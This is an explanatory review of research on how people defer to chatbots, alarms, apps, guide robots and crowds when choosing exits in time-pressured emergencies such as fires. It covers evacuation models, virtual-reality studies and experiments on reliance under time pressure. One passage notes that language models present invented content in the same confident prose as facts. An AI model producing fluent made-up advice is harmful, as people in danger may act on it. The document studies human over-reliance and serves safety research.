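# Automation complacency and deference to chatbots in time-pressured emergencies

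## The question and the terms it needs

Automation complacency is the habit of checking an automated system too little because one assumes it is working well. The term comes from aviation, where investigators applied it to pilots and air-traffic controllers who had stopped verifying their systems when an accident was close. For decades the people at risk were mostly trained operators in charge of particular machines. A chatbot is a program that answers free-form questions in conversation, and current ones run on large language models, which produce text on almost any subject. Chatbots have widened the group at risk because anyone with a phone can ask one for advice, including people in danger who have very little time.

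Suppose a visitor smells smoke on the fourth floor of an office building she has never been in before. She asks the chatbot on her phone which exit to use, and the answer is the east stairwell. When she opens the door to the corridor, everyone in it is running west.

The smoke is an environmental cue, a sign of danger or safety in the surroundings. A hot door handle or a lit exit sign would be one too. The running crowd is a social cue, information she takes from what other people are doing. She is also under time pressure, which means she has less time to look, think or act than she would choose.

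If she turns east, she defers to the chatbot. Deference means acting on an adviser's word when one's own senses, knowledge or companions point another way. It is not always a mistake, since it saves her if the crowd is running towards the fire. It also doesn't require trust. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behaviour, distinct from the attitude behind it. The visitor may think poorly of chatbots and still go east because she has no better information.

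### How deference goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) uses a formal definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to two kinds of error.

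A commission error is doing something wrong because the aid advised it. The visitor makes one if she enters a smoke-filled east stairwell because the chatbot told her to. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on simulated flight and other control tasks, Skitka distinguishes two routes to this error. People may never look for information that could contradict the aid, or they may see contradictory information and discount it. The visitor might not look at the east door, or she might notice smoke coming under it and go through anyway. The difference matters for prevention because a reminder to look helps only in the first case.

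A person makes an omission error when they fail to act because an automated aid didn't prompt them to. For example, an office worker might smell something burning but stay at his desk because the fire alarm is silent.

Automation complacency is closely related to automation bias, though researchers long studied the two separately. The main difference is that researchers look for complacency in how little a person checks the automation, and for bias in how much weight the person gives its output. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, explained both in terms of attention. It found that complacency arises when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Someone gathering up children and coats in a smoky corridor also has competing tasks, but the finding concerns operators of technical systems and applies to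 her only by analogy.

### Four kinds of machine adviser

Much of what researchers know about these errors comes from studies of machines that differ from chatbots in what they sense and how they deliver advice.

| Adviser | What it senses at the scene | How it communicates | What starts the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm or alert | One hazard, such as smoke or heat near a detector | A sound, a light or a short fixed message | The hazard, or an official who sends a warning |
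| Navigation app | The phone's position, which it matches to a stored map | A route, turn by turn | The user enters a destination, and prompts then follow unasked |
| Guide robot | Its surroundings, through cameras and distance sensors | Movement, gestures or a lit sign | The robot approaches and leads |
| Chatbot | Usually nothing beyond what the user types, says or shows it | Sentences, often with reasons | The user asks |

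An alarm usually doesn't indicate which exit to use, so it can conflict with a crowd's behavior over whether to leave but seldom over which way to go. A navigation app tracks the user's location and gives a direction, but its map can show a flooded road as open. A guide robot is in the same corridor as the person it leads, and researchers have simulated evacuations in which the robot's directions conflicted with the crowd's movement.

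If the visitor typed only that she smelled smoke and needed a way out, the chatbot's answer took no account of the crowd, the hot door or, unless the program could find a plan of the building, the layout of her floor. She has a better view of the corridor, though the chatbot may supply better general knowledge, such as that she should keep out of the lifts. Its advice is weakest when it names a particular exit, which is the advice she now has to weigh against the crowd. A photograph or live video from her phone would provide some of the missing information, but filming would take seconds. How accurate chatbots are in emergencies is a separate question.

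A chatbot answers only when asked, so its silence carries no information, and the classic omission error, staying put because no alarm has sounded, hardly applies to it. A related error can occur when the answer leaves out a step, such as feeling the door for heat before opening it, and the user skips that step because nothing prompted her. The people who receive advice are also self-selected, since they were unsure enough to ask, so how often they follow it is weak evidence about everyone else in the building.

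Advice from a human expert comes with hesitation, qualifications and occasional admissions of ignorance, and Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports the argument that these signs prompt the listener to question the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models often present invented content in the same fluent and confident prose as facts. A chatbot can also give a reason for anything. Some of its reasons are placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but add no relevant information, such as "take the east stairwell, because that is your best way out."

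Conversation also makes deference harder to measure. While an alarm either rings or doesn't, a chatbot may give arguments for both stairwells, weakly recommend one, and change its recommendation when the user objects. If the user accepts its argument about smoke but still runs with the crowd, it is not obvious whether she relied on the chatbot.

### What a test has to show

To find out whether people defer too readily, an experimenter has to set the adviser against another cue, know which is right, and count separately how often people follow right and wrong advice. The experiment also needs a comparison group that gets no advice from the machine. In *Analysis of pedestrian wayfinding under herd effect in VR fire evacuation*, which simulated a fire in a library, about 70% of participants took whichever of two routes the whole simulated crowd took. If a chatbot had recommended the same route,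 an experimenter could easily have attributed the crowd's influence to the chatbot.

One of Skitka's experiments is a model for such a test. Eighty students ran a simulated flight task with 100 events to respond to, and half of the students had an automated aid. Those students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and other instruments were always right. The aid missed six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

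Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students working without it. When the aid gave wrong instructions that their own instruments contradicted, students made an average of 3.92 of the six possible commission errors, and only one student made none. The aid still raised the overall score from about 84 correct responses to about 89.

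A high rate of following would not have been enough to show this. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a person's reliance level only over the cases where she and the machine disagree, since agreement reveals nothing about who influenced whom:

reliance level = Pr(she chooses the machine's advice, given that it differs from her own first choice)

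They compare how often people follow the advice with how often an ideally rational person would follow it if that person had the same information and wanted the best expected result. Over-reliance means following the advice more often than that person would.

Suppose 100 visitors each see a chatbot point one way and a crowd go the other, and exactly one of them is right in each case. If the chatbot is right in 90 cases and visitors can't tell when it is wrong, they do best to follow it every time. Ten of them will go the wrong way, but none of the ten has over-relied on it. If visitors followed it only 80% of the time, they would be relying on it too little. If the chatbot is right in only 20 cases, visitors do best never to follow it, and following it 40% of the time is far too often.

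An aid's accuracy when it conflicts with other evidence therefore matters more than its overall accuracy, and the two can be quite different. The aid in Skitka's study gave correct instructions 94% of the time. But the gauges were always right, so the aid was wrong whenever it contradicted them, and it was never rational to follow it in those cases. The students followed it in about two-thirds of them.

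Guo and colleagues' framework assumes that a person has formed her own view before she consults the machine, which fits an emergency badly. Skitka's students were busy steering and may not have read the gauge at all, and a visitor who has just smelled smoke may have no exit in mind. Looking takes time, and in a fire a fair assessment has to account for that.

People can also follow advice at the right rate but on the wrong occasions. Two groups might each follow the chatbot in half of all conflicts, one whenever the chatbot is right and the other at random. Guo and colleagues use the term "discrimination loss" for the loss that results when a person fails to distinguish cases where the machine does better from cases where she does. The visitor who notices smoke under the east door could use it to tell these cases apart.

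The term for this ability is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it. They conclude that the two simplest measures, how often people agree with the machine and how often they switch to its answer, do not show whether reliance was appropriate, because neither considers whether the person or the machine was right. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. This makes a switch easy to spot but is less realistic, because people in a burning building don't record a first choice. Twenty of the experiments also used lay participants, which is a drawback for research on doctors but much less of one for research on evacuation, where most people are laypeople.

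Combining right and wrong advice into one score can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI system's advice raised one such score, appropriate reliance, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, explanations barely changed the override rate, which is the share of cases in which a person who has received advice does something else. The rate was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

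*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* describes a roughly similar test with chatbots, using reasoning puzzles. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered questions and could consult a chatbot if they wished. Hidden instructions made its answers right or wrong at random. In one experiment with 359 participants, people who consulted the chatbot followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*.

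The second figure covers only people who had chosen to ask the chatbot, and many of them would have failed unaided, so accuracy is firmer evidence. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports accuracy of about 46% without the chatbot, 71% when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong. The 15-point drop from 46% to 31% means that wrong advice led people to miss questions they would otherwise have got right. However, these participants had no signs of danger or moving crowd to weigh against the advice, and no published experiment appears to have set a present-day chatbot against a crowd or visible danger in an evacuation.

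### Two opposing expectations

Researchers have reasons to make opposite predictions about the visitor in the corridor. One is that people under stress rely too much on machines. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that when a task demands more than people can process, they may rely on a model's output without verifying it, and a fire makes such demands.

An experiment in *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) supports this. Fifty-two participants diagnosed an invented disease in computer-generated creatures, with advice from software that was wrong on 12 of the 40 images. Some participants read that the disease was life-threatening and that they could lose a £4.50 bonus. The others read that it was mild and had £1.50 at risk. The high-stakes group took longer to decide but accepted more of the wrong advice. Johnson had predicted that higher stakes would make people more critical of the software.

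The other expectation is that people turn away from machines when a decision is serious. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human over machine advice, often after seeing the machine err. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, add the condition that the person must know the machine is the better choice. They asked 143 students to choose between an algorithm with a 70% chance of success and a human expert with a 60% chance, and paid €4 for a success. The odds were the same in every scenario. For trivial services such as recipes and weather forecasts, 70.8% of students chose the algorithm. For serious ones, such as driving passengers or reading medical scans, 50.7% did. This suggests that the visitor might well run with the crowd even if she knew that the chatbot was more often right.

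Both experiments raised the stakes only hypothetically. Neither frightened anyone or tested the effect of a deadline, whereas a fire causes both fear and time pressure. They also measured different decisions. The students in Filiz's laboratory chose which adviser to use, while Johnson's participants already had the machine's answer on the screen. Someone could be reluctant to consult a chatbot about a fire but still follow its advice after asking.

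## How people decide to leave, and which way, without a machine's advice

Without her phone, the visitor would still have to decide whether to leave the building and which way to go. Even deciding whether to leave is often hard. A smell of smoke may come from burnt toast and an alarm may be a drill, so people usually try to find out what is happening before they move.

The Protective Action Decision Model is one of the most widely used accounts of how people decide to leave and which way to go. Lindell and Perry (2012), in *The Protective Action Decision Model*, present a revised version that draws on research into hurricanes, floods, earthquakes and other hazards. In the model, environmental cues, social cues and warnings start the decision process. A warning is a message someone sends through a channel such as a siren, a radio broadcast or a knock on the door.

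### From the first cue to a decision

Information about a threat has to reach people, and they have to pay attention to it and interpret it correctly. Any of these steps can fail. In Saragosa, Texas, tornado warnings on an English-language radio station did not reach residents who listened to Spanish-language stations. Some hazards are much easier to recognise than others. A tornado's funnel cloud is unmistakable, but people can easily misread the sea drawing back before a tsunami, and they cannot sense ionising radiation at all.

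Once a person has understood the cue, she makes three judgements. She judges how likely the threat is to harm her and how badly. She judges how well each available action would protect her and how much time, effort and knowledge it needs. She also judges the other people involved, for example whether the guard shouting at her knows where the fire is. She bases her decision on these judgements, though a locked door can still stop her from acting on it.

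Lindell and Perry present this as a typical sequence and expect few people to go through every step. Someone who hears an order from a highly credible source may simply obey it. But someone who is unsure at any stage looks for more information before going on, and may still be unsure afterward. This can continue until it is too late to act.

### Why people wait

Fire researchers distinguish the time before people start to leave from the time they spend moving. The time before leaving can be as long as the time spent moving, or longer (Kinateder, Kuligowski and colleagues, 2015, *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*). It includes the period before the alarm, the search for information and any first protective steps. Many computer models of evacuation treat this period crudely, so their estimates of how long a building takes to empty are less certain.

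People seem to leave sooner when they feel in more danger, but the evidence is mixed. Much of it comes from survivors of the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center. In a survey of 1,444 survivors, 70% said they left because they judged the situation dangerous, and those who thought it serious had nearly four times the odds of leaving with less delay. Another study, of 803 survivors, found no direct effect of perceived risk on delay. However, it measured perceived risk with a yes-or-no question about whether other people were in danger of being killed, which is a rough guide to how threatened the respondents themselves felt. Both studies also relied on survivors' memories of how they had felt.

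Other people can prolong the wait. *A Virtual Reality Exit Choice Experiment* (Lu, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) recounts classic experiments by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which people were less likely to act in an emergency when others were present. The effect was strongest when the other person was an actor who did not react. In an office, colleagues who keep typing are a social cue that nothing is wrong, while colleagues putting on their coats are a cue to leave. Evacuation experiments in a cinema suggest that such cues matter more when the alarm is vague, because people took more notice of their neighbours after a bell than after a recorded message.

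Lindell and Perry report that panic rarely occurs in disasters, though people often blame it for bad decisions. They attribute inappropriate responses more often to inadequate information than to faulty thinking. Someone who runs towards a blocked exit may have reasoned sensibly from what she knew. If so, good advice could help her a great deal, and bad advice could mislead her even though she is thinking clearly.

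Panic is rare, but stress can still affect how people choose an exit. *Human exit route choice in virtual crowd evacuations* (Bode and Codling, 2013) found that people under stress were less likely to abandon a congested exit. A later experiment with more than 450 people, reported in *Information use by humans during dynamic route choice in virtual crowd evacuations* (Bode, Kemloh Wagoum and Codling, 2015), found that participants chose exits mainly by the length and speed of the queues, but that stress again made them less able or willing to change their first choice. Bode, Kemloh Wagoum and Codling caution against applying the result directly to real evacuations.

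### When signs, crowds and staff point different ways

People who don't know a building often leave by the route they came in and fail to notice or follow the exit signs, according to *Analysis of the use of behavioral data from virtual reality for calibration*. People may not follow even a sign in plain view. *Wayfinding in Interior Environments*, a review, describes an experiment in which people faced a door and an emergency exit sign pointing away from it. Half of them used the door, although it had no exit marking.

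In *Modeling competing guidance on evacuation choices under time pressure using virtual reality* (2025), 20 people made 2,125 choices between two exits. "DO NOT ENTER" signs influenced their choices more than "EXIT" signs did.

Bode, Kemloh Wagoum and Codling (2014), in *Human responses to multiple sources of directional information in virtual crowd evacuations*, asked more than 500 people to choose exit routes in an interactive virtual environment. Participants had signs, the movement of a simulated crowd or memorised information to guide them, alone or in combination. When each source appeared alone, only the signs significantly affected the route people took. But fewer people followed the signs when the crowd moved the other way, so the crowd did influence people, which testing each source alone would have missed.

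The size of the crowd and how it divides also affect which exit people choose. In Kinateder and Warren's *Exit choice during evacuation is influenced by both the size and proportion*, 45 people, 15 in each of three experiments, wore headsets and physically walked to one of two exits after a fire alarm. A crowd of 10 or 20 virtual people split between the exits in proportions that varied from trial to trial.

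With the crowd of 10, participants were more likely to follow a larger majority. In the fitted model, a typical participant had about a 49% chance of following a 60% majority, 67% for a 90% majority and 76% when everyone went the same way. With the crowd of 20, the chance stayed close to 50% until the crowd was unanimous, when it rose to about 70%. Kinateder and Warren suggest that three tendencies compete: people are drawn to the majority, they avoid likely bottlenecks, and they dislike being the only one to use an unknown exit.

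If people avoid bottlenecks, the width of the doors should affect which exit they choose. In the large crowd, there was moderate evidence that participants avoided the busier exit when 80% of the crowd used it and the doors were one metre wide. With wider doors, they showed no preference. This is weak evidence that people avoid bottlenecks, because the overall pattern of choices did not differ significantly between the three experiments.

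Human authority had a much larger effect. Lu and colleagues placed 131 people in a virtual metro station during a fire evacuation. Any other evacuees always went to the right-hand exit. In some scenarios a fire warden whistled and directed people to the left-hand exit. The warden was dressed as metro staff for half of the participants and as a firefighter for the other half. Each participant made eight choices. The table gives the share who went right, with the crowd and against the warden.

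| Evacuees going right | No warden | Staff member directing left | Firefighter directing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 6% | 6% |
| 1 | 65% | 6% | 2% |
| 10 | 64% | 14% | 9% |
| 20 | 72% | 15% | 8% |

Even with 20 people going the other way, about 85% of participants followed the staff member and 92% followed the firefighter. Lu and colleagues fitted a model in which each exit has a score, and the exit with the higher score is more likely to attract people. Apart from a small constant for the right-hand exit, the score is:

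score = 0.035 × (number of evacuees using the exit) + 2.739 (if a warden directs people there) + 0.559 (if the warden is a firefighter)

In the model, it would take about 78 evacuees to cancel out one staff member (2.739 / 0.035) and about 94 to cancel out one firefighter. These figures are better read as signs of a large difference than as forecasts, because no crowd tested had more than 20 people and the model assumes that every extra person has the same effect. In the experiment, one evacuee drew as many participants to the right as ten did. The firefighter's advantage over the staff member was also statistically uncertain (p = 0.09).

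The metro participants saw no fire or smoke. In *Human decision-making in crowds in a virtual flood scenario*, Arshaghi, Lawson and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a crowd heads into visible danger. Across four experiments, 84 people each had to reach a rescue team on the far side of a flooded road, either by wading through the water or by taking a longer, dry route over a bridge.

In the first experiment, which had 12 participants and water at hip to waist height, one person waded in when there was no crowd, one when the crowd took the bridge, and five when the crowd waded in. Later experiments, with 24 people each, showed the same tendency at that depth. When five virtual people waded in, 21% of participants followed, and when 20 did, 29% followed. Half of participants followed the crowd into the water when they could not see the rescue team from the start, compared with 38%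 when they could.

In Arshaghi and colleagues' study, a crowd made participants more likely to wade into floodwater, but at waist depth at least half of them still took the bridge in every condition. The paper's description of participants as tending to follow crowds into floodwater is stronger than these figures justify. Between 48% and 67% of participants followed the crowd into ankle-deep water, but only between 0% and 21% followed it into water at chest to shoulder height. These are ranges because the manuscript's text and results table disagree, though both show that fewer people followed the crowd into deeper water.

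Participants' accounts suggest that the crowd also changed how dangerous the water looked. Nearly half of those in the second experiment thought that the water's depth or force had changed between trials, although it had not. One participant in the third explained that the water "didn't look too deep since they went through." Lu and colleagues cite a similar finding from fire research, a virtual-reality study in which people avoided smoky exits unless they saw others get through. People in these situations may feel no conflict between what the crowd does and what they see, because they have already used the crowd to interpret the scene. An experimenter testing chatbot advice that conflicts with visible danger therefore needs to know how dangerous the scene looks to participants.

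### Why the results differ

Familiarity explains some of the disagreement. People often head for entrances they know, and *Modeling protective action decision-making in earthquakes by using explainable machine learning* notes that they also often move with familiar people. Virtual buildings largely remove both influences, because participants know neither the building nor the people in it. The evidence on familiar routes is mixed, since Bode and Codling found no inherent preference for them. In the flood experiments, participants grew more confident about ignoring the crowd once they had learned the route, and some said they would have followed the crowd on their first attempt.

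Visibility also affects which way people go. Kinateder and Warren describe a study in which volunteers repeatedly left a classroom. They tended to choose routes that others were not using, even longer ones, when they could see, but stayed in physical contact and followed one another when blindfolded. Smoke could also make people follow one another, but most virtual experiments on exit choice show both exits clearly.

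The crowds differed between experiments. In the metro station and the library fire, all the virtual people went the same way, and most participants followed them. Unanimity also led Kinateder and Warren's participants to follow a large crowd. When a crowd splits, people have a reason to look at queues and doors instead.

Authority depends partly on a person's everyday role. At the King's Cross underground station fire in London, passengers responded more readily to police than to station staff, according to an accident review that Lu and colleagues cite. People may also see authority where there is none. One flood participant thought a policeman was in the crowd and so took its route to be the right one.

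The experiments differ in realism and in what they ask people to do. The metro participants chose by pressing a button, reported little fear and rated the virtual evacuees as less realistic than the warden, which may have weakened the crowd's influence. Repeated trials can also teach people that neither exit will hurt them. Some studies find that people follow others more in a stressful virtual evacuation than in calm wayfinding, but *The interaction between map complexity and crowd movement on navigation decisions* points out that other studies find no tendency to follow others, even in emergencies. The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size, and none of the percentages here is a good estimate of what people would do in a burning building.

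### Whether to trust the crowd

Many safety researchers treat following the crowd as an error. The library study recommends training people not to follow others blindly. In his published review of the flood study, however, the crowd psychologist John Drury pointed out that what most people do is often a good guide to what one should do. He also objected to the word "herding", which suggests animal instinct, and Arshaghi and colleagues dropped it.

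A crowd's reliability as a guide depends on how its members chose their direction. If 30 office workers know the building and each independently chose the west stairwell, their agreement is strong evidence that it is the best route. But if 29 of them are following the first person who ran, the crowd is only as reliable as that person. A visitor can't tell these cases apart by watching, so she can learn more by asking one of the workers why they are going west than by counting them.

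The whole crowd can also choose the wrong route, as on the flooded road, where the dry bridge was available all along. Even when it chooses a good exit, it may be too large to get through quickly. Suppose one person per second can get through a door and 60 people are waiting. An equally safe exit with no queue is then quicker if it is less than a minute's walk further away. Kinateder and Warren discuss experiments and simulations by Milad Haghani and Majid Sarvi that fit this reasoning. Participants tended not to follow the majority, and in the simulations following it slowed evacuation. However, an exit may have no queue because people have found it blocked.

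A chatbot that contradicts the crowd could be right in any of these situations, but it would need different information in each: where the fire is, how many people are at each door, or whether the unused exit is open.

### When people look for outside advice

In Lindell and Perry's model, people search for information when they are uncertain, so that is when they may consult a chatbot. The visitor might be unsure whether the smell is dangerous, whether she should leave or which stairwell to take. A colleague or guard would often answer her questions. The metro experiment suggests that most people have little reason to look further when a warden is there giving clear directions. The visitor is more likely to reach for her phone if she is alone, if the signs are missing or contradict each other, or if the crowd is heading towards something that looks dangerous.

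These moments leave very different amounts of time. While she is still wondering about the smell, she may have minutes, and a good answer could shorten the delay before she leaves, though a vague one could send her through the loop again. At the corridor door she may have only seconds. In the first flood experiment, participants took an average of 13.8 seconds to start moving when the crowd waded into the water, compared with 7.5 seconds when it took the bridge. Typing a question and reading the reply would probably take longer than either.

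The model does not predict who would ask a chatbot. *From perception to action in public health emergencies* notes that the model is deliberately general about how people seek, avoid and check information under uncertainty. The model does suggest how they might treat the answer. *How IoT Enables the Protective Action Decision Model (PADM)* classes readings from air-quality sensors as a new kind of environmental cue, because they let people detect hazards they cannot see. A chatbot that knows only what the visitor has typed gives her no such cue. Its answer is closer to a warning, whose source she has to judge for expertise and honesty. The warden in the metro station wore a uniform, stood in front of the participants and could see the exits. The chatbot gives her none of these reasons to believe it, so the warden's success is a poor guide to how often she would follow its advice.

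## How time pressure changes the use of machine advice

At the corridor door, the visitor may have ten seconds to choose a stairwell. Haste can push her towards the chatbot's answer in two ways.

One effect of time pressure is that people can gather less evidence themselves. Given a minute, someone in a building fire could feel the door, look for smoke at both ends of the corridor and find an exit sign. In ten seconds, she can only glance once and guess. Following the chatbot may then be sensible, because her own answer has become less reliable, even though the chatbot's has not improved.

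People in a hurry also check the advice less. Smoke may be coming under the east door, where she would see it if she turned her head, but she sets off without looking and makes an error she could have avoided.

To tell these routes apart, an experimenter needs to measure how accurate people are before they see the advice and how much information they look at afterwards, as well as how often they follow it.

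### Haste, fear and bodily stress

A fire usually causes time pressure, fear and bodily stress, which are distinct. Fear is an emotional response to a threat, and bodily stress is the physical reaction, such as a racing heart. Time pressure can occur without danger, as when a student is short of time in an exam, and someone trapped in a lift during a fire may be terrified but have nothing to decide.

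Researchers create time pressure mainly by telling people to hurry or by setting a time limit, according to *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior*. Some researchers use the same limit for everyone, which puts more pressure on slower people, and others adjust it to each person's normal speed. Time pressure often causes some stress, but a countdown on a screen is much less stressful than a real emergency such as a fire.

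Evidence on stronger stress comes from emergency medicine. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 ambulance clinicians and reviewed earlier research. The effect of acute stress depends partly on whether people think they can cope. It can improve attention and movement if they do, but tends to impair working memory and recall if the demands seem too great. In one simulated cardiac emergency, paramedics under high stress still completed well-rehearsed checklist steps, but they communicated less well, remembered less of the case and received lower overall ratings.

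Stress can also narrow attention, so that a responder concentrating on a procedure misses a radio message or a nearby hazard. The visitor may focus on her phone and miss the smoke under the door, or focus on the smoke and never finish reading the answer. She also has no rehearsed checklist to fall back on.

The experiments on machine advice described below all varied time pressure. None was designed to frighten people, so they are evidence about haste and only indirectly about fear.

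### Faces shown for two seconds

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 participants to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, a task familiar from passport control. Each participant saw pairs of unfamiliar faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds before the photographs disappeared. Participants then gave an answer, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and gave a final answer, with no time limit on either answer. The system was right 92.3% of the time, and participants were told this in the instructions.

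| Viewing time | Accuracy before the verdict | Accuracy after the verdict | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

The first column of percentages is calculated from the averages Hua and colleagues report. The system improved accuracy at every viewing time, and significantly more at 2 seconds than at 10. Participants also changed their answers significantly more often at 2 seconds, almost always to match the system.

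More changed answers do not necessarily mean more deference, though. People who had only glimpsed the faces made more mistakes, so they disagreed with the system more often, which gave them more chances to change their answers. If participants were about as accurate on the pairs the system got wrong as on the others, they would have disagreed with it on roughly 39% of pairs at 2 seconds and 35% at 10 seconds, and switched to its answer in about 45% and 42% of those disagreements. On this estimate, more than half of the rise in changed answers came from the extra disagreements, and the rest from a slightly greater willingness to switch.

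Participants were also right to follow the system more often. They averaged 78.9% with its help, but would have scored 92.3% if they had followed its advice every time. If they could not tell when it was wrong, they relied on it too little at all three viewing times.

Hua and colleagues predicted that hurried participants would endorse more of the system's errors, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). On pairs the system got wrong, participants' accuracy fell after they saw its verdict, by 44% of its earlier level at 2 seconds, 45% at 5 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. These figures are broadly in the predicted direction, but each block of 26 pairs contained only two errors, too few to confirm or rule out the effect.

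An earlier preregistered version of the experiment found the same pattern, but none of the effects were statistically significant. Hua and colleagues suggest that its faces were too easy to match, which left the system little room to help. This explanation is plausible and fits the idea that people rely on a machine when their own evidence is poor. But the positive result comes from a second attempt with a harder task.

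The data on participants' confidence support the same conclusion. When participants had called their first answer a guess, they switched to the system's verdict on 30% of the pairs it got right and 33% of those it got wrong. When they had felt certain, they switched on 6.7% of both. These percentages include pairs on which participants already agreed with the system, so they understate how often people gave way when they disagreed. Still, the results suggest that people decided whether to switch based on their own doubts and had little sense of when the system was wrong.

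The photographs were not shown again, so nobody could use them to check the verdict. The experiment therefore shows what happens when time pressure weakens people's evidence, but not whether it stops them from checking. The visitor, by contrast, can still look at the door after the chatbot answers.

### Whether hurried people check less

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) measured how much of a bag's X-ray image people inspected for themselves before deciding. The image was hidden, and participants uncovered it piece by piece with a mouse. They had either 5 or 10 seconds for each bag, and on half of the trials they had an aid that was right 85% of the time.

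Hua and colleagues describe a similar task with medical X-rays, in which people searched less of the image when they were hurried and had an aid. Some of that is unavoidable because a shorter time limit leaves less time to search, so the useful comparison is with people who are equally hurried but have no aid.

*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes more direct evidence from Tatasciore and Loft. Participants assigned unmanned vehicles to missions and could accept or reject automated advice. They caught fewer of its errors when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25. They may have accepted faulty advice because they skipped the check or ran out of time to finish it.

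Salatino and colleagues asked 36 military cadets and officers to play drone operators and decide whether to attack, with 4 or 15 seconds for each decision. They expected haste to increase reliance on an AI adviser, but they report that the time limit had no effect on how often participants attacked. Participants felt slightly less responsible under the shorter limit, with an average rating of 70.8 compared with 73.3 on a scale from −100 to 100. These ratings don't measure whether participants followed the advice, although Salatino and colleagues take the difference as support for over-reliance.

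Experts show a mixed pattern too. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI prediction. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. To see how far advice moves an estimate, researchers often use a measure called the weight of advice:

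weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI predicts 40% and the final estimate is 30%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely.

Using a version of this measure, Rosbach and colleagues found that the pathologists gave the AI more weight when time was short, though they still gave slightly more to their own first estimates. In about 7% of assisted estimates, wrong advice led a pathologist to abandon a correct judgement. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Some of the change between estimates may be unrelated to the AI, since a pathologist could easily give a different estimate of the same image two weeks later.

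Researchers disagree about how consistently time pressure increases reliance on machine advice. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a new measure of reliance on AI, describes the evidence for an increase as "robust". It tests the measure partly by checking whether scores are higher under a short deadline, so those scores aren't independent evidence of the effect. Rosbach and colleagues, whose work it cites, describe earlier findings as mixed. They cite Rieger and Manzey as evidence of reduced reliance in time-critical situations, while Salatino and colleagues describe a luggage-screening experiment by the same pair in which participants agreed with many wrong recommendations.

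Studies may disagree partly because they put time pressure on different parts of the decision. People who have less time before the advice arrives gather weaker evidence of their own, while a shortage of time afterwards limits how well they can check the advice. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the two separately. The effect of the time before the advice depended on the task. People followed the AI more often when they had more time for the final decision, whereas they should have followed it less if haste mainly prevented checking. Hou and colleagues, summarising other research, report that ample time after the advice makes blind adherence less likely. The two findings are compatible if people who take longer to check often conclude that the advice is right.

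Haste therefore probably weakens people's own evidence. It may also stop them from checking the advice, though that is less settled.

### A chatbot and a 30-second limit

Unlike those advisers, the one in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* was a chatbot. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School tested how people used it with and without a time limit, on the puzzles mentioned earlier. The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

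The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now well behind the best ones. When the hidden instructions made it answer incorrectly, it gave the tempting answer with a short justification.

In Study 1, participants with access to a chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they usually followed its answer, right or wrong. Access raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

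Study 2 added a time limit for 228 of its 485 participants, who had 30 seconds for each puzzle, including any time they spent with the chatbot. The others had no limit. On one puzzle that everyone had to solve without the chatbot, accuracy was 32.6% with the limit and 46.9% without it.

Hurried participants did not consult the chatbot more or follow it more than the others did, so haste did not simply make people more deferential. They consulted it on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for the others. When they did, they followed 72.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 74.6%, and 67.4% of its right answers, compared with 80.3%. The drop for right answers may partly reflect people running out of time, since typing a question and reading the reply used up some of the 30 seconds.

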